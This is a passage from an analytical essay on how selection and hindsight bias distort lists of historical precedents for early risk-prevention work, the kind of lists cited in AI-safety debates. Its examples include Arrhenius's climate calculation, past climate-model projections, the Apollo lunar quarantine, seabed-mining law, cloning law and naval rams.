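For anticipatory work, *k* is therefore more likely to be above 1, but its plausible range is still so wide that Shulman was close to right about the 2013 list.

### What selection does to causal lessons

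People who read a list of successes tend to look for what they have in common. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, showed how badly this can mislead in comparative politics. Scholars had studied a handful of fast-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments had tightly controlled workers, and many of the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps a country grow. They hadn't checked whether governments in slow-growing countries did the same.

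Geddes gave each developing country a score from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where the state banned or wholly controlled unions or where violence against workers was very severe. She then compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for 7%, and the relationship was slightly negative. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, they accounted for 1%. As Geddes pointed out, such a simple test can't prove that repression has no effect, but the pattern that had persuaded people did not appear in either of the other two groups.

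The East Asian result is the more worrying one for anyone collecting precedents, because a specialist can select for growth without intending to. Average growth in East Asia was 5.2% a year, against 1.0% in Africa, so choosing to study the region largely meant choosing fast-growing countries. AI Impacts ended up in a similar position when all four of its closest matches to AI safety work came from the history of nuclear weapons. Any features those cases share may be just as common among forgotten efforts in fields that never produced anything like the bomb.

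A study's end date can also bias it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that groups competing for income through inflation would eventually learn that this was futile. His evidence was a history of Chile that ended in 1961, when inflation had fallen from 33% to 10% in two years. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned this. A judgment about an early warning can be wrong for the same reason if its evidence ends in an unusually good or bad year.

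Leaving out failures also tends to make risky strategies look better than they are. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argued that risky practices can seem to improve performance among surviving companies even if they make no difference across all companies. Suppose 100 firms each stake everything on one product, and another 100 spread their money across several. Half of the risky firms earn 20%, and the other half lose 20% and close. Every cautious firm breaks even. The average return is zero in both groups, but among the surviving firms, the risky ones earn 20% and the cautious ones earn nothing.

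Denrell concluded that surviving firms make concentrated bets look better than diversified ones. The same bias could affect the choice between targeted and broad preparation, because a secret patent or a one-man campaign is a concentrated bet. If the failed bets disappear, the remembered cases will make targeted work look better even where broad work does equally well on average. That would be a reason to discount a list of precedents offered against Muehlhauser's proposition P, the claim that nudging specific distant events is very hard. However, this bias depends on failures being out of sight, and some, such as Albania's bunkers, are still visible.

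According to Krakovsky (2004), the idea came to Denrell at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought that people also need those qualities to fail spectacularly. He adds that observers tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it didn't, so the bias can remain even when there are records of the failures.

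Telling readers that the examples are one-sided may not help much. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (2021), Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues showed people five start-ups that had each reached a billion-dollar valuation. For each company, one group saw a founder who had graduated from college, and another saw a founder who had dropped out. Participants had to confirm that they understood the examples were biased. They then bet on either a graduate or a dropout as the founder of another company that would reach a billion dollars, and earned a dollar if they chose correctly. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on the dropout than those who had seen graduates.

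The participants were online workers making small bets, so the effect on people arguing about AI may well be smaller. But a writer who cites Szilárd and Asilomar and admits to picking them by hand should still expect readers to be more convinced than they ought to be.

### What a selected list can still show

A list of successes proves that success is possible, and it is also the right place to test whether some condition is necessary, whatever the value of *k*. Every success must have a necessary condition, so one success that lacks it refutes the claim. Failures have no bearing on the test. Mahoney and Goertz write that qualitative researchers typically look for necessary and sufficient causes and concentrate on positive cases.

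Testing whether a condition is necessary requires a firm definition of that condition. The sociologist Theda Skocpol studied the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions and argued that foreign pressure, such as defeat in war or the threat of invasion, had contributed to nearly all revolutionary crises. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol's theory required. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without having lost a war in the preceding twenty years. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), concluded that foreign threat cannot be a necessary condition. Geddes was more cautious because she had counted only wars that ended in invasion or lost territory, and milder threats might have met Skocpol's definition.

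Sekhon also found some support in the same data for a weaker claim, that foreign threat makes revolution more likely. One of the eight defeats led to a revolution, compared with about one in 18 of the twenty-year periods without a defeat, or one in 34 if he counted those periods more generously. This support is weak because it depends on a single revolution, in Bolivia in 1952. He could make the comparison only because Geddes had included countries that had no revolution.

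Passing the test of necessity may also mean very little. Denrell tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth.

Seawright notes that other scholars disputed Geddes's critique, and that researchers on qualitative methods no longer give it sustained attention. Sekhon found no consensus on how much selection matters in tests for necessary conditions, but he found broad agreement that it causes serious bias in claims about probabilities. A claim that early efforts "mostly" succeed or fail is a claim about probabilities.

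A list that includes both successes and failures can also suggest what separates them, even if *k* is unknown. If efforts led by eminent scientists account for six successes and two failures in the list, and other efforts for two successes and four failures, the listed odds of success are 3 to 1 with an eminent leader and 1 to 2 without, a sixfold difference. If *k* is 10 for both groups, the true success rates are only 23% and 5%, but the true odds still differ by a factor of six because *k* cancels out in the ratio.

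*k* cancels only if it is the same in both groups. Suppose fame makes an eminent scientist's successes especially memorable, so that *k* is 60 for the first group and still 10 for the second. Both groups then have a true success rate of 5%, so the eminent leaders did not improve the odds of success.

Medical researchers often choose cases by outcome on purpose, and political scientists can do so too. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, dealt with rare events such as wars. A researcher can collect all the events, add a random sample of cases where the event didn't occur, and correct for the imbalance afterwards. Anticipatory work can't yet use this method because there is no list of failures from which to draw a random sample.

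### A study of self-governance

The closest comparison of this kind in the AI debate came from a summer research project. In *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (2021), Loke asked when scientists or companies agree among themselves to limit a danger, with little government involvement. Loke collected 20 leads by searching the internet, reading the literature and asking colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. After spending one or two hours on each, Loke rated how far private actors led the effort, whether the danger fell on outsiders, and whether the effort concerned a technology. The selection is better than most because none of these criteria depends on how the effort turned out.

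Seven cases looked similar enough to AI development. Loke dropped one because too little information was available, and compared the other six. Besides Szilárd's campaign for nuclear secrecy and Asilomar, they included attempts by biology journals to restrict dangerous papers, by makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers, and by the nanotechnology industry to govern itself. Loke identified five factors that seemed to make self-governance likelier:

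- events had made the risk vivid
- the government looked ready to step in
- the field was small
- gatekeepers such as journals or large customers supported the effort
- scientists with strong credentials supported it

The comparison is useful because it includes failures. Loke found that the nanotechnology effort failed where the risk was not vivid, and that synthetic biologists failed where they lacked support from gatekeepers. Conditions were better for DNA screening, where four companies held 80% of the market and large pharmaceutical firms pressed them to act. The cases can also test whether a condition is necessary. Loke saw no threat of regulation behind Szilárd's campaign, so if that campaign counts as successful self-governance, such a threat is not necessary for success.

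Loke acknowledged that the ratings were subjective, that several of the cases came from biotechnology, and that it was hard to say how much each factor mattered. Six cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, especially since the most successful efforts had nearly all of them. Another limit is that Loke studied what makes self-governance happen, and people can reach an agreement that doesn't make anyone safer.

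The finding most relevant to early AI safety work is that efforts succeeded once some event had made the danger vivid. If that holds generally, people who act on abstract arguments years in advance should expect little cooperation. But Loke's two most successful cases are also the two most famous, and a vivid danger helps make a story famous. It would be hard to find, in a couple of hours on the internet, a quiet agreement among researchers that headed off a danger before anyone else had noticed it. If the search missed such successes, *k* would be higher for efforts with a vivid danger than for the rest, and the comparison would exaggerate how much vividness helps.

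## Why are vindicated forecasts such as those on climate remembered?

In 1951 the climatologist C. E. P. Brooks wrote in a standard reference work that scientists had abandoned the idea that adding carbon dioxide to the air would change the climate. Anyone listing failed forecasts that year could have included Svante Arrhenius's calculation of that effect. By 2013 Arrhenius was the earliest entry on Muehlhauser and Sinick's list, and they had first thought of him as a success. His calculation had not changed, but global warming had become a major field of science, and people had looked back to see who thought of it first.

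### What Arrhenius calculated

In *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid* (1896), Arrhenius calculated how much the earth's surface temperature would change if the air held more or less carbon dioxide. He used the astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of the heat reaching the ground from the full moon at different heights in the sky. When the moon is low, its rays pass through more air, and therefore more carbon dioxide and water vapour, so Arrhenius could estimate how strongly each gas absorbs heat.

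Arrhenius then divided most of the globe into boxes of 10 degrees of latitude by 20 of longitude. For each box and season, he changed the carbon dioxide level, calculated the new temperature, allowed for the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, and corrected the temperature. *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (Crawford, 1997) reports estimates that this took between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations.

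Doubling the carbon dioxide gave a warming of about 5°C near the equator and 6°C at higher latitudes. Arrhenius also noticed that each multiplication of the gas by the same factor adds roughly the same amount of warming. In modern notation:

Δ*T* = *S* × log₂(*C*/*C*₀)

Here *C*/*C*₀ is the new concentration divided by the old one, and *S* is the warming from one doubling. Climate scientists still use this rule, but with a lower *S*. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a best estimate of 3°C and a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. The claim that Arrhenius came within 2°C is therefore true for the top of the likely range, but his figure was two to three degrees above the best estimate. Nobody can check his figure directly, because carbon dioxide has not yet doubled and has risen by a little under half since 1896.

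The figure for a doubling was also an extrapolation. Langley's data covered only levels between two-thirds and one and a half times the existing one, and Arrhenius warned that his values for larger increases were probably too high. In *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997), the historian Spencer Weart calls the calculations "almost worthless" because the absorption data were poor and Arrhenius could only crudely estimate feedbacks such as clouds and snow. Weart thinks Arrhenius showed, at best, that the effect might be large enough to matter. In *Can we know what to do about AI?*, Sinick called the chemistry sound, since the equation is still in use. These judgments are compatible because the equation was sound, but the number was probably as close as it was partly by luck.

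### What the short version leaves out

The list Sinick posted in *Can we know what to do about AI?* credits Arrhenius with predicting human-caused climate change in 1896. His famous paper of that year, *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air*, makes no such prediction, as Robert Rohde points out in a cover note to his copy. Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages, and he calculated that they could have occurred if carbon dioxide had fallen to between 55% and 62% of its level in his day.

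In the paper, Arrhenius mentions coal only in a passage he translated from his colleague Arvid Högbom, a geologist. Högbom estimated that burning the world's yearly 500 million tons of coal added about a thousandth to the carbon dioxide in the air, and that limestone formation removed as much. But according to Crawford, Arrhenius did predict warming from coal in a popular lecture in Stockholm that February, so the date on the list is right even though the paper is the wrong source.

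Arrhenius badly misjudged the timing. According to Weart's *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2018), he expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to take perhaps 3,000 years at the 1896 rate of burning. (Crawford gives 3,000 years without oceans and 500 with them, but these figures must be reversed, because oceans slow the rise.) By 1908 industry was burning much more coal, and Arrhenius thought warming might appear within a few centuries. The world now burns about 17 times as much coal as in Högbom's estimate, and also a great deal of oil and gas. On present trends, carbon dioxide will have doubled by around the end of this century, roughly 200 years after the lecture.

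He did not see any danger either. He told his audience that their descendants would live "under a warmer sky and in a less harsh environment". Other eminent scientists felt the same way. The chemist Walther Nernst even imagined setting fire to useless coal seams to warm the earth.

Arrhenius had little influence for half a century. The only immediate response on record came from the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin, who was also interested in the ice ages. In 1900 Knut Ångström, an expert on the solar spectrum, reported that when his assistant cut the amount of carbon dioxide in a tube by a third, the amount of heat passing through it hardly changed. Ångström concluded that the gas was already blocking all the heat it could, so adding more would make no difference.

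He was wrong, because heat escapes to space from the thin upper air, where extra gas still matters. But his argument convinced nearly everyone who had taken an interest, and Arrhenius's long reply made no impression. In 1938 the engineer Guy Callendar tried to revive the theory, and most meteorologists dismissed him too.

Weart traces much of the new evidence in the 1950s to unrelated work: infrared research for the military, carbon dating and studies of nuclear waste in the oceans. The theory had survived because textbook writers kept mentioning it to refute it, and that may have helped later researchers recognise the question. There is little sign that Arrhenius brought the discovery forward by much.

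Arrhenius is a fair example of someone who understood part of a distant problem, but a poor example of anticipatory work, because he made no preparations and recommended none. In June 2013, Sinick thought the case should lower confidence that predicting the far future is useful. People mostly ignored what Arrhenius got right, and they would have done harm if they had burned more coal to enjoy the benefits he expected.

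### The climate models since 1970

A single forecast from 1896 is weak evidence of how well scientists predict the climate. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues collected the forecasts of a whole field and compared them with what happened. They started with a rule for which forecasts to include, which makes their study one of the better models for scoring historical precedents.

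"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" covers papers published before the early 1990s that gave future global temperatures for at least two points in time, along with future carbon dioxide levels. A literature search found 11 such papers, containing 14 projections. For later years, the study uses the main projections from the IPCC's 1990, 1995 and 2001 reports. Its main analysis excludes the 2007 report because ten years of data were too few to test it.

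Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the warming that followed, and 14 were consistent once the team accounted for how actual emissions and other influences on the climate differed from the modellers' assumptions.

The rule does not depend on whether a forecast came true, and the team included a clear miss, a 1971 projection by Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider of far less warming than has occurred. The team also scored each projection for skill, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming no warming. Rasool and Schneider's projection scored 0.19, against an average of 0.69.

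But the rule excludes some forecasts. Arrhenius's table has no dates, so it could not qualify. Neither could vague warnings, whether of warming or of a new ice age, and these may well have a worse record than numerical forecasts. The physicist Gilbert Plass wrote in 1959 that the world would warm by more than 3°F by the end of the century, but it warmed by well under 2°F in the entire twentieth century. Plass's forecast is not among the eleven papers, and adding it would lower the score a little. A reader of the study also asked why it left out the best-known climate model of the 1980s, which was used to predict a "nuclear winter". That forecast depended on a nuclear war, so nobody can score it.

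These gaps matter less than the choice of field. The inclusion rule is fair to forecasts within climate science, but it can't correct for the choice of that field. Researchers had reason to evaluate old climate models because climate modelling had become an important science with influential critics. According to Sinick's notes on Nate Silver's book, models meant to forecast earthquakes more precisely have generally done worse than a simple statistical law. Anyone asking how well scientists forecast nature decades ahead would have to count both fields.

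The 17 projections also amount to fewer than 17 independent tests. Three are scenarios from a 1988 paper by James Hansen's team, two come from the team's 1981 paper, and all 17 rest on much the same physics. Some passed partly because the test was easy. A projection counted as consistent if its gap from the observations could plausibly be zero, which is more likely when the data are noisy and cover a short period. The 2001 report's skill score, for example, could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.98.

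A projection could also be right for the wrong reasons. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 on temperature, one of the best results. He had overestimated the climate's sensitivity and underestimated the forces acting on it, and the two errors cancelled. John Sawyer's 1972 forecast was also among the most accurate early ones, but Gavin Schmidt, who co-wrote the study, concedes in a post about it that the forecast was "somewhat fortuitous" (*How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?*, 2019).

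In a comment on the post, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. said the study confirmed that Hansen's 1988 forecasts "ran hot". The scenario Hansen had called most plausible did overstate later warming by about 54%. Much of the error came from the scenario's assumptions about methane and other gases. The combined warming influence of human activity grew 27% faster in the scenario than in reality. Once the team corrected for that, the model agreed with observations.

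Pielke himself had written in 2008 that there was no point in faulting Hansen for failing to predict energy use or policy, so the correction is fair to the physicists. But someone preparing for a danger also needs to know what people will do, and Arrhenius made his largest error in predicting that. For that person, the uncorrected score of 10 out of 17 is more relevant.

### Surviving fields and their ancestors

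In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), Herbert Butterfield criticised other historians for interpreting the past in terms of the present. They divided historical figures into those who had helped bring about the modern world and those who had resisted it. They presented Protestant reformers such as Luther as champions of religious liberty, though few of the reformers had wanted it. Butterfield thought the problem was worst in short histories, because writers who abridge cut the qualifications first.

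The magazine article *Future Calculations* in Distillations says Arrhenius began his calculations in the mid-1890s to prove that human activity might warm Sweden. Crawford instead says he was trying to explain the ice ages, and that his model attracted little interest until the 1970s, when scientists placed it in the new context of global warming. Hausfather and colleagues cite his 1896 paper in their opening sentence as an early physics-based model. The citation is justified, but it also shows how scientists in a successful field continue to cite its early work.

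Arrhenius did less well on the question he cared about, which was what caused the ice ages. He was pleased to have refuted James Croll, who had argued that changes in the earth's orbit caused them. Scientists now think that orbital changes set the timing of the ice ages and that carbon dioxide amplified them. Arrhenius was right that both hemispheres froze at the same time, which Croll had denied. If people today worried about ice ages instead of coal, lists of precedents might well name Croll instead of Arrhenius.

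The sociologist Robert Merton distinguished early scientists who anticipated a later discovery from those who only hinted at it. Readers can recognise such hints, which he called adumbrations, because they already know what was found later. Merton was wary of scholars who hunted for adumbrations, since a determined search will turn up a forerunner for almost any idea.

The search can also correct an injustice, as it did for the American scientist Eunice Foote. In 1856 she found that carbon dioxide traps heat, and suggested that the earth would be warmer if its air contained more of the gas. Scientists ignored her. Weart notes that she has seldom received credit, and the history he cites for her work dates from 2011. Foote had far more than a hint, but her work was rediscovered because climate science is important. An equally good paper in a field that came to nothing would probably still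 be unread.

### Hindsight bias

Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge the forecasts they do remember. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one part of his first experiment, participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with a list of four ways it could have ended. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the result and told each of four other groups that a different ending had happened. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account.

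| Ending | Estimate by people told nothing | Estimate by people told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The British won, so three of the groups found good reasons for something that never happened. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated the probability of the reported outcome.

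The quarrel between Arrhenius and Ångström is easy to misjudge in hindsight. Sinick's first impression was that Arrhenius had been a much more accomplished scientist, so Ångström's objection deserved little weight, though he said he hadn't looked into it further. But in 1900, Ångström was a specialist in measuring radiation and had new laboratory results, while Arrhenius was a chemist who had used another man's observations of the moon and would not win his Nobel Prize for another three years. A careful outsider could reasonably have sided with Ångström, as most experts did.

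Hindsight can make early warnings in general look more reliable. It can also reduce the credit a forecaster gets for a particular warning, because once an event seems inevitable, predicting it can look like common sense. Sinick dismissed Szilárd's case partly because the destructive potential of a chain reaction seemed "pretty obvious", but it is hard to know how obvious it would have seemed to Sinick in 1934.

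### Correct lines from long documents

Forecasters who make enough predictions will get some right. Norman Rasmussen's 1975 reactor safety study discussed tidal waves as a possible cause of a nuclear disaster, and in 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Sinick pointed out in *Can we know what to do about AI?* that the study ran to 21 volumes, by his count, so someone could have picked out the passage afterwards. But the study's summary rated the risk from such waves as negligible because it assumed that designers of coastal plants would allow for the largest waves they could expect.

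If a document names 100 independent hazards, each with a 3% chance of occurring in the next few decades, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A reader who sees only the passage on a hazard that occurred will think the writers had remarkable foresight.

Someone hostile to the study could instead cite its estimate of one accident with core damage in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. The accident at Three Mile Island came after about 500. If the estimate had been right for all reactors, the chance of such an accident by then would have been about 2.5%. But Sinick noted that the study had not covered the type of reactor at Three Mile Island, so this isn't a clear failure either. A safety study is supposed to list many hazards, so one would have to score all of this study's forecasts to judge them. Sinick thought its lasting value lay in its method of estimating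 risks.

Selection of this kind can occur even within a short paper. In 1957 the oceanographer Roger Revelle and the chemist Hans Suess published an article concluding that the oceans must have absorbed most of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. One paragraph explained that seawater chemistry lets the surface layer take up only about a tenth as much extra gas as a simple calculation suggests, so the gas would build up in the air. Weart found Revelle's own copy of the draft, with this paragraph taped on as an afterthought. The paragraph is now famous, but people have forgotten the rest of the article, which it virtually contradicts.

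Selective memory also applies to a single scientist's career. Few people who cite Arrhenius's foresight on climate mention that late in life he described Venus as a dripping wet world covered largely in swamps. Its surface is hot enough to melt lead because carbon dioxide causes an enormous greenhouse effect there.

### Famous failures and *The Limits to Growth*

People also remember forecasts that are thought to have failed. *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model to explore what would happen if population, industry and pollution kept growing on a finite planet, and it owes much of its fame to its reputation for failure.

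Sinick initially dismissed the book partly in the belief that its authors had missed or underplayed people's ability to replace a scarce resource with another. Muehlhauser asked whether the analysis was actually wrong, because without knowing that, they could only guess from the authors' age and prestige. Sinick then browsed a synopsis of the authors' thirty-year update and thought even less of the work, because the evidence looked cherry-picked.

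When he finally read most of the original book, he found a long discussion of substitution in its fourth chapter. The book argued that unlimited resources would not solve the problem, because growing industry would still produce growing pollution, and removing the last of it becomes extremely expensive. Its main claim was conditional: society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. It explicitly made no specific predictions, and it recommended no policies.

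A claim about 2100 can't have failed or succeeded yet, although Graham Turner argued in 2008 that the book's projections had been accurate so far. Vipul Naik, who advised Sinick, warned that a model can make cautious predictions for the next few decades and bold ones for later decades, so early accuracy is little evidence for the predicted collapse.

Sinick suspected that less careful writers had damaged the reputation of *The Limits to Growth*. In the late 1960s the biologist Paul Ehrlich told a television interviewer that "the end" would come within the next fifteen years. The book predicted nothing like that, but many people remember the two together.

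The book and Arrhenius's paper have probably both stayed famous because people still argue about the environment. One side can cite the paper as a warning that came true, and the other can cite the book as a prophecy of doom that didn't. In a dispute like this the recall ratio may be close to 1, though both stories have lost their awkward details. Nobody has a similar reason to cite failed forecasts on subjects that people no longer argue about.

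Sinick's first verdict on the book had also affected his view of MIRI. In June he wrote that one of the main reasons to doubt that MIRI could do valuable work on AI forecasting was that its team, like the book's authors, was young and inexperienced. After he read the book, that comparison no longer counted against MIRI.

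## Which early efforts have dropped out of view?

In the 1960s the US government built a laboratory to contain any germs brought back from the Moon. People no longer argue about that risk, though they still argue about *The Limits to Growth*. The laboratory is one of several well-documented efforts to prepare for something that came late, took another form or never happened. Others are the rules diplomats wrote for mining the deep seabed, a treaty against weather weapons, early laws against human cloning, and the rams that navies fitted to their battleships. None of these was among the eleven cases Sinick posted in 2013.

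### Quarantine for the Moon

In February 1960 the Space Science Board of the US National Academy of Sciences warned that life might exist on other worlds and recommended precautions with any samples from the Moon. Most scientists thought the Moon was lifeless. The astronomer Carl Sagan agreed that harmful organisms were extremely unlikely, but argued that they might "multiply explosively" on Earth and that nobody should take the risk. According to Carter's *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001), NASA took little notice until Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about the danger at a budget hearing in April 1963.

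The first plan for receiving Moon rocks, in February 1964, was a clean room about ten feet square to protect the rocks from contamination. That July a conference of federal agencies insisted that the facility also protect the Earth from anything harmful in the rocks, and the estimate rose to over $23 million. After much trimming, Congress approved $8.1 million for construction in August 1966. NASA had also budgeted $7 million for special equipment and $1.6 million a year for running costs. George Mueller, NASA's head of manned space flight, told one hearing that the chance of bringing back anything deadly was one in a hundred million, and told a later hearing that it was one in a billion.

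Even at those odds, the laboratory was not obviously a waste. If the germs would have killed all 3.4 billion people then alive, a chance of one in a hundred million amounts to 34 expected deaths, and building and equipping the laboratory cost about $440,000 per expected death prevented. At one in a billion, the figure is about $4.4 million. Both figures assume that the quarantine would have worked, and it probably wouldn't have.

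The original plan was to lift the sealed capsule out of the sea with the astronauts inside. NASA's recovery staff said the capsule was too heavy to lift safely, and that filtering its vents would leave the crew short of breathable air. So the capsule vented into the open air, and the crew climbed out into a raft in the Pacific. An engineer proposed testing the quarantine laboratory with the microbe that causes Q fever, which makes people ill for several days but seldom kills. NASA's managers and the committee of federal agencies overseeing the quarantine objected. Staff signed the last certificate of readiness less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 splashed down in July 1969.

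The astronauts spent three weeks in isolation while technicians exposed mice, shrimp, clams and dozens of kinds of plants to lunar material and found nothing harmful. Carter concluded that the laboratory "functioned well" as a containment facility, with two breaches that sent six workers into quarantine. A year later, the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) judged the quarantine a failure. The Council wrote that if the Moon had carried lethal microbes, they would have infected the Earth in both the Pacific Ocean and Houston, Texas.

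More recent work supports the Council. The historian Dagomar Degroot went through the inspection reports and found that 24 workers had been exposed, according to Deccan Herald's *Cosmic Luck*, and that NASA largely hid the failures from the public. IFLScience's *After Returning From the Moon the Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* quotes him as saying that the protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". A list of precedents compiled from Carter's article alone would probably have counted the protocol as a success.

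The Council blamed the short schedule, an overcomplicated vacuum chamber and the attitude of the staff. Many of the scientists were sure the Moon was sterile and knew that the capsule had already broken the quarantine at sea, so they left many breaches unreported.

By Berger's six features, the Apollo 11 case is closer to AI safety work than Asilomar is, mainly because most scientists weren't worried. It falls short on early action, since the first warning came only nine years before the landing. Ray's *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* introduced the case to effective altruists as an example of a government working hard to prevent an entirely hypothetical existential risk. That made it less obscure, but it is still far less familiar in the AI debate than the atomic bomb.

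NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14 in 1971, and later turned most of the laboratory into offices. Some of the work survives in NASA's distinction between "restricted" samples, which might carry life and must be contained, and "unrestricted" ones. Ray notes that rocks from Mars would be restricted. The Council studied the Apollo quarantine mainly to plan a better one for Mars, with more time, simpler equipment and no one able to overrule it for convenience.

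### Rules for mines that nobody has opened

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, called for the deep seabed to become the "common heritage of mankind". He wanted to prevent an arms race on the ocean floor and the dumping of nuclear waste there. He had also read the American engineer John Mero on polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps rich in manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, and wanted the whole world to share the wealth expected from them.

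Fifteen years of diplomacy followed. *To the Deep End or Out of Their Depth?* (Carboex, 2023) recounts that the industrial countries wanted rules that would attract private investors, while developing countries wanted a powerful international authority that could limit output, distribute profits and technology, and run its own mining company. The International Seabed Authority (2022) describes the resulting chapter as the longest in the Law of the Sea Convention and the hardest to negotiate. The United States and several other industrial countries refused to sign the convention in 1982 because of this chapter.

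At the time, deep-ocean mining seemed close to starting. *Dreams of Optimizing the Ocean* (Carboex, 2024) describes a 1970 test in which the company Deepsea Ventures sucked nodules up from about 800 metres. Later consortia raised tons of them from far deeper water. *The Common Heritage of Mankind*, a law article written during the talks, stated that events in 1974 had clearly shown deep-ocean mining to be feasible and economically attractive, and that unsettled law was delaying it.

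The CIA may have caused some of the excitement. In the 1970s it used a ship, the *Glomar Explorer*, to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine, and told the public the ship was looking for minerals. In 1978 a real mining consortium, which included Lockheed and Shell, leased the ship for its own tests.

Interest in deep-sea mining faded by the early 1980s because metal prices slumped, the engineering was difficult and the law was still in dispute. Carboex observes that people often present the industry as entirely new, even though companies rushed into it in the 1970s, and that no full commercial operation has ever taken place.

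Governments and companies are now using the results of the negotiations, which someone judging the case in 1990 would probably have called a waste. The Seabed Authority, which the convention created, has issued 31 exploration contracts, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the authority still has no rules for commercial mining and delayed them again in July 2026.

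The United States is relying on a 1980 law that Impossible Metals, a mining company, describes as a stopgap until the treaty talks produced something Washington could accept. A company can now apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit under this law at the same time. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that a Canadian firm expected a decision by mid-December on mining in international waters.

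It is less clear whether the preparation has done good. The negotiators foresaw the industry but spent much of their effort on dividing profits that have not arrived. Today the dispute is largely about damage to the ocean floor, and more than 40 governments have taken positions against mining in international waters. This is Ord's nearsightedness on a large scale, although the convention does have a whole chapter on pollution.

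Preparation can also leave gaps when other people rely on it. In *The plume carries no flag*, Mathlouthi (2026) points out that the London Convention, a 1972 treaty on dumping waste at sea, left out discharges from seabed mining because its drafters assumed that a future seabed regime would deal with them. American permits issued outside that regime would expose the gap. Mathlouthi argues that customary international law still obliges the United States to prevent such pollution, but this obligation protects the sea less than a rule written for the purpose would.

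### Weather weapons, human clones and rams

From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, hoping that a longer rainy season would turn North Vietnam's supply roads to mud. After the operation became public, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a 1977 convention against the hostile use of environmental modification. The drafters had in mind much worse than cloud seeding, such as artificial earthquakes, tidal waves and changes to the climate.

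No army is known to have used such weapons. The treaty may have discouraged research on them, but governments were giving up something that had never worked well, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty mattered. It required little beyond the diplomats' time. Its members have held only two review conferences, in 1984 and 1992. Lawyers now cite it in debates about cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, although it permits peaceful uses and was not written with global warming in mind.

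Britain's early law on cloning shows how a precaution can fail because the technology takes another form. In 1990, six years before the birth of Dolly the sheep, Parliament prohibited replacing the nucleus of a cell in a human embryo. The scientists who made Dolly instead put a nucleus into an unfertilised egg, so they did not start with an embryo. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that the 1990 Act did not cover embryos made this way. Parliament passed an emergency ban on reproductive cloning within three weeks, and higher courts later overturned the ruling.

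The specific clause had failed, but the same Act had also set up a regulator to license work on embryos. In 2004 that regulator approved Britain's first research on cloned human embryos, on condition that they were not used to start a pregnancy. The regulator could handle a technique that lawmakers had not foreseen, which is a small piece of evidence for broad preparation. No birth of a cloned human has yet been confirmed. Bans in many countries may have helped, but cloning animals often ends in miscarriage or deformity, and few people want a cloned child.

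The ram was a much more damaging mistake. In 1866 an Austrian warship rammed and sank an Italian ironclad at the Battle of Lissa. Guns of the time struggled to pierce armour, so naval planners expected more battles at close quarters. But guns and torpedoes improved, and ships began to fight at distances where ramming was impossible. The reader who suggested the case in *Can we know what to do about AI?* pointed out that rams sank friendly ships in peacetime. In 1893 HMS *Camperdown* accidentally rammed the British flagship *Victoria*, and 358 men died.

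The ram fits less neatly than the other cases because it was an ancient weapon that had recently helped win a battle. Naval planners were wrong about the kind of war they would fight. Even so, engineers found in towing tests that a ram-like bulge below the waterline reduced drag, which is why many large ships now have a bulbous bow.

### How an effort disappears

Space agencies still know about the Apollo quarantine, maritime lawyers about Pardo's speech, and naval historians about the ram. These cases are missing from the AI debate because the people who compile lists of precedents mostly work outside those fields and start with the examples an educated person happens to know. Unlike Arrhenius's work, the ram is not connected to a field that matters today. Seabed mining may soon become an important field, and if it does, writers will probably rediscover Pardo as a visionary.

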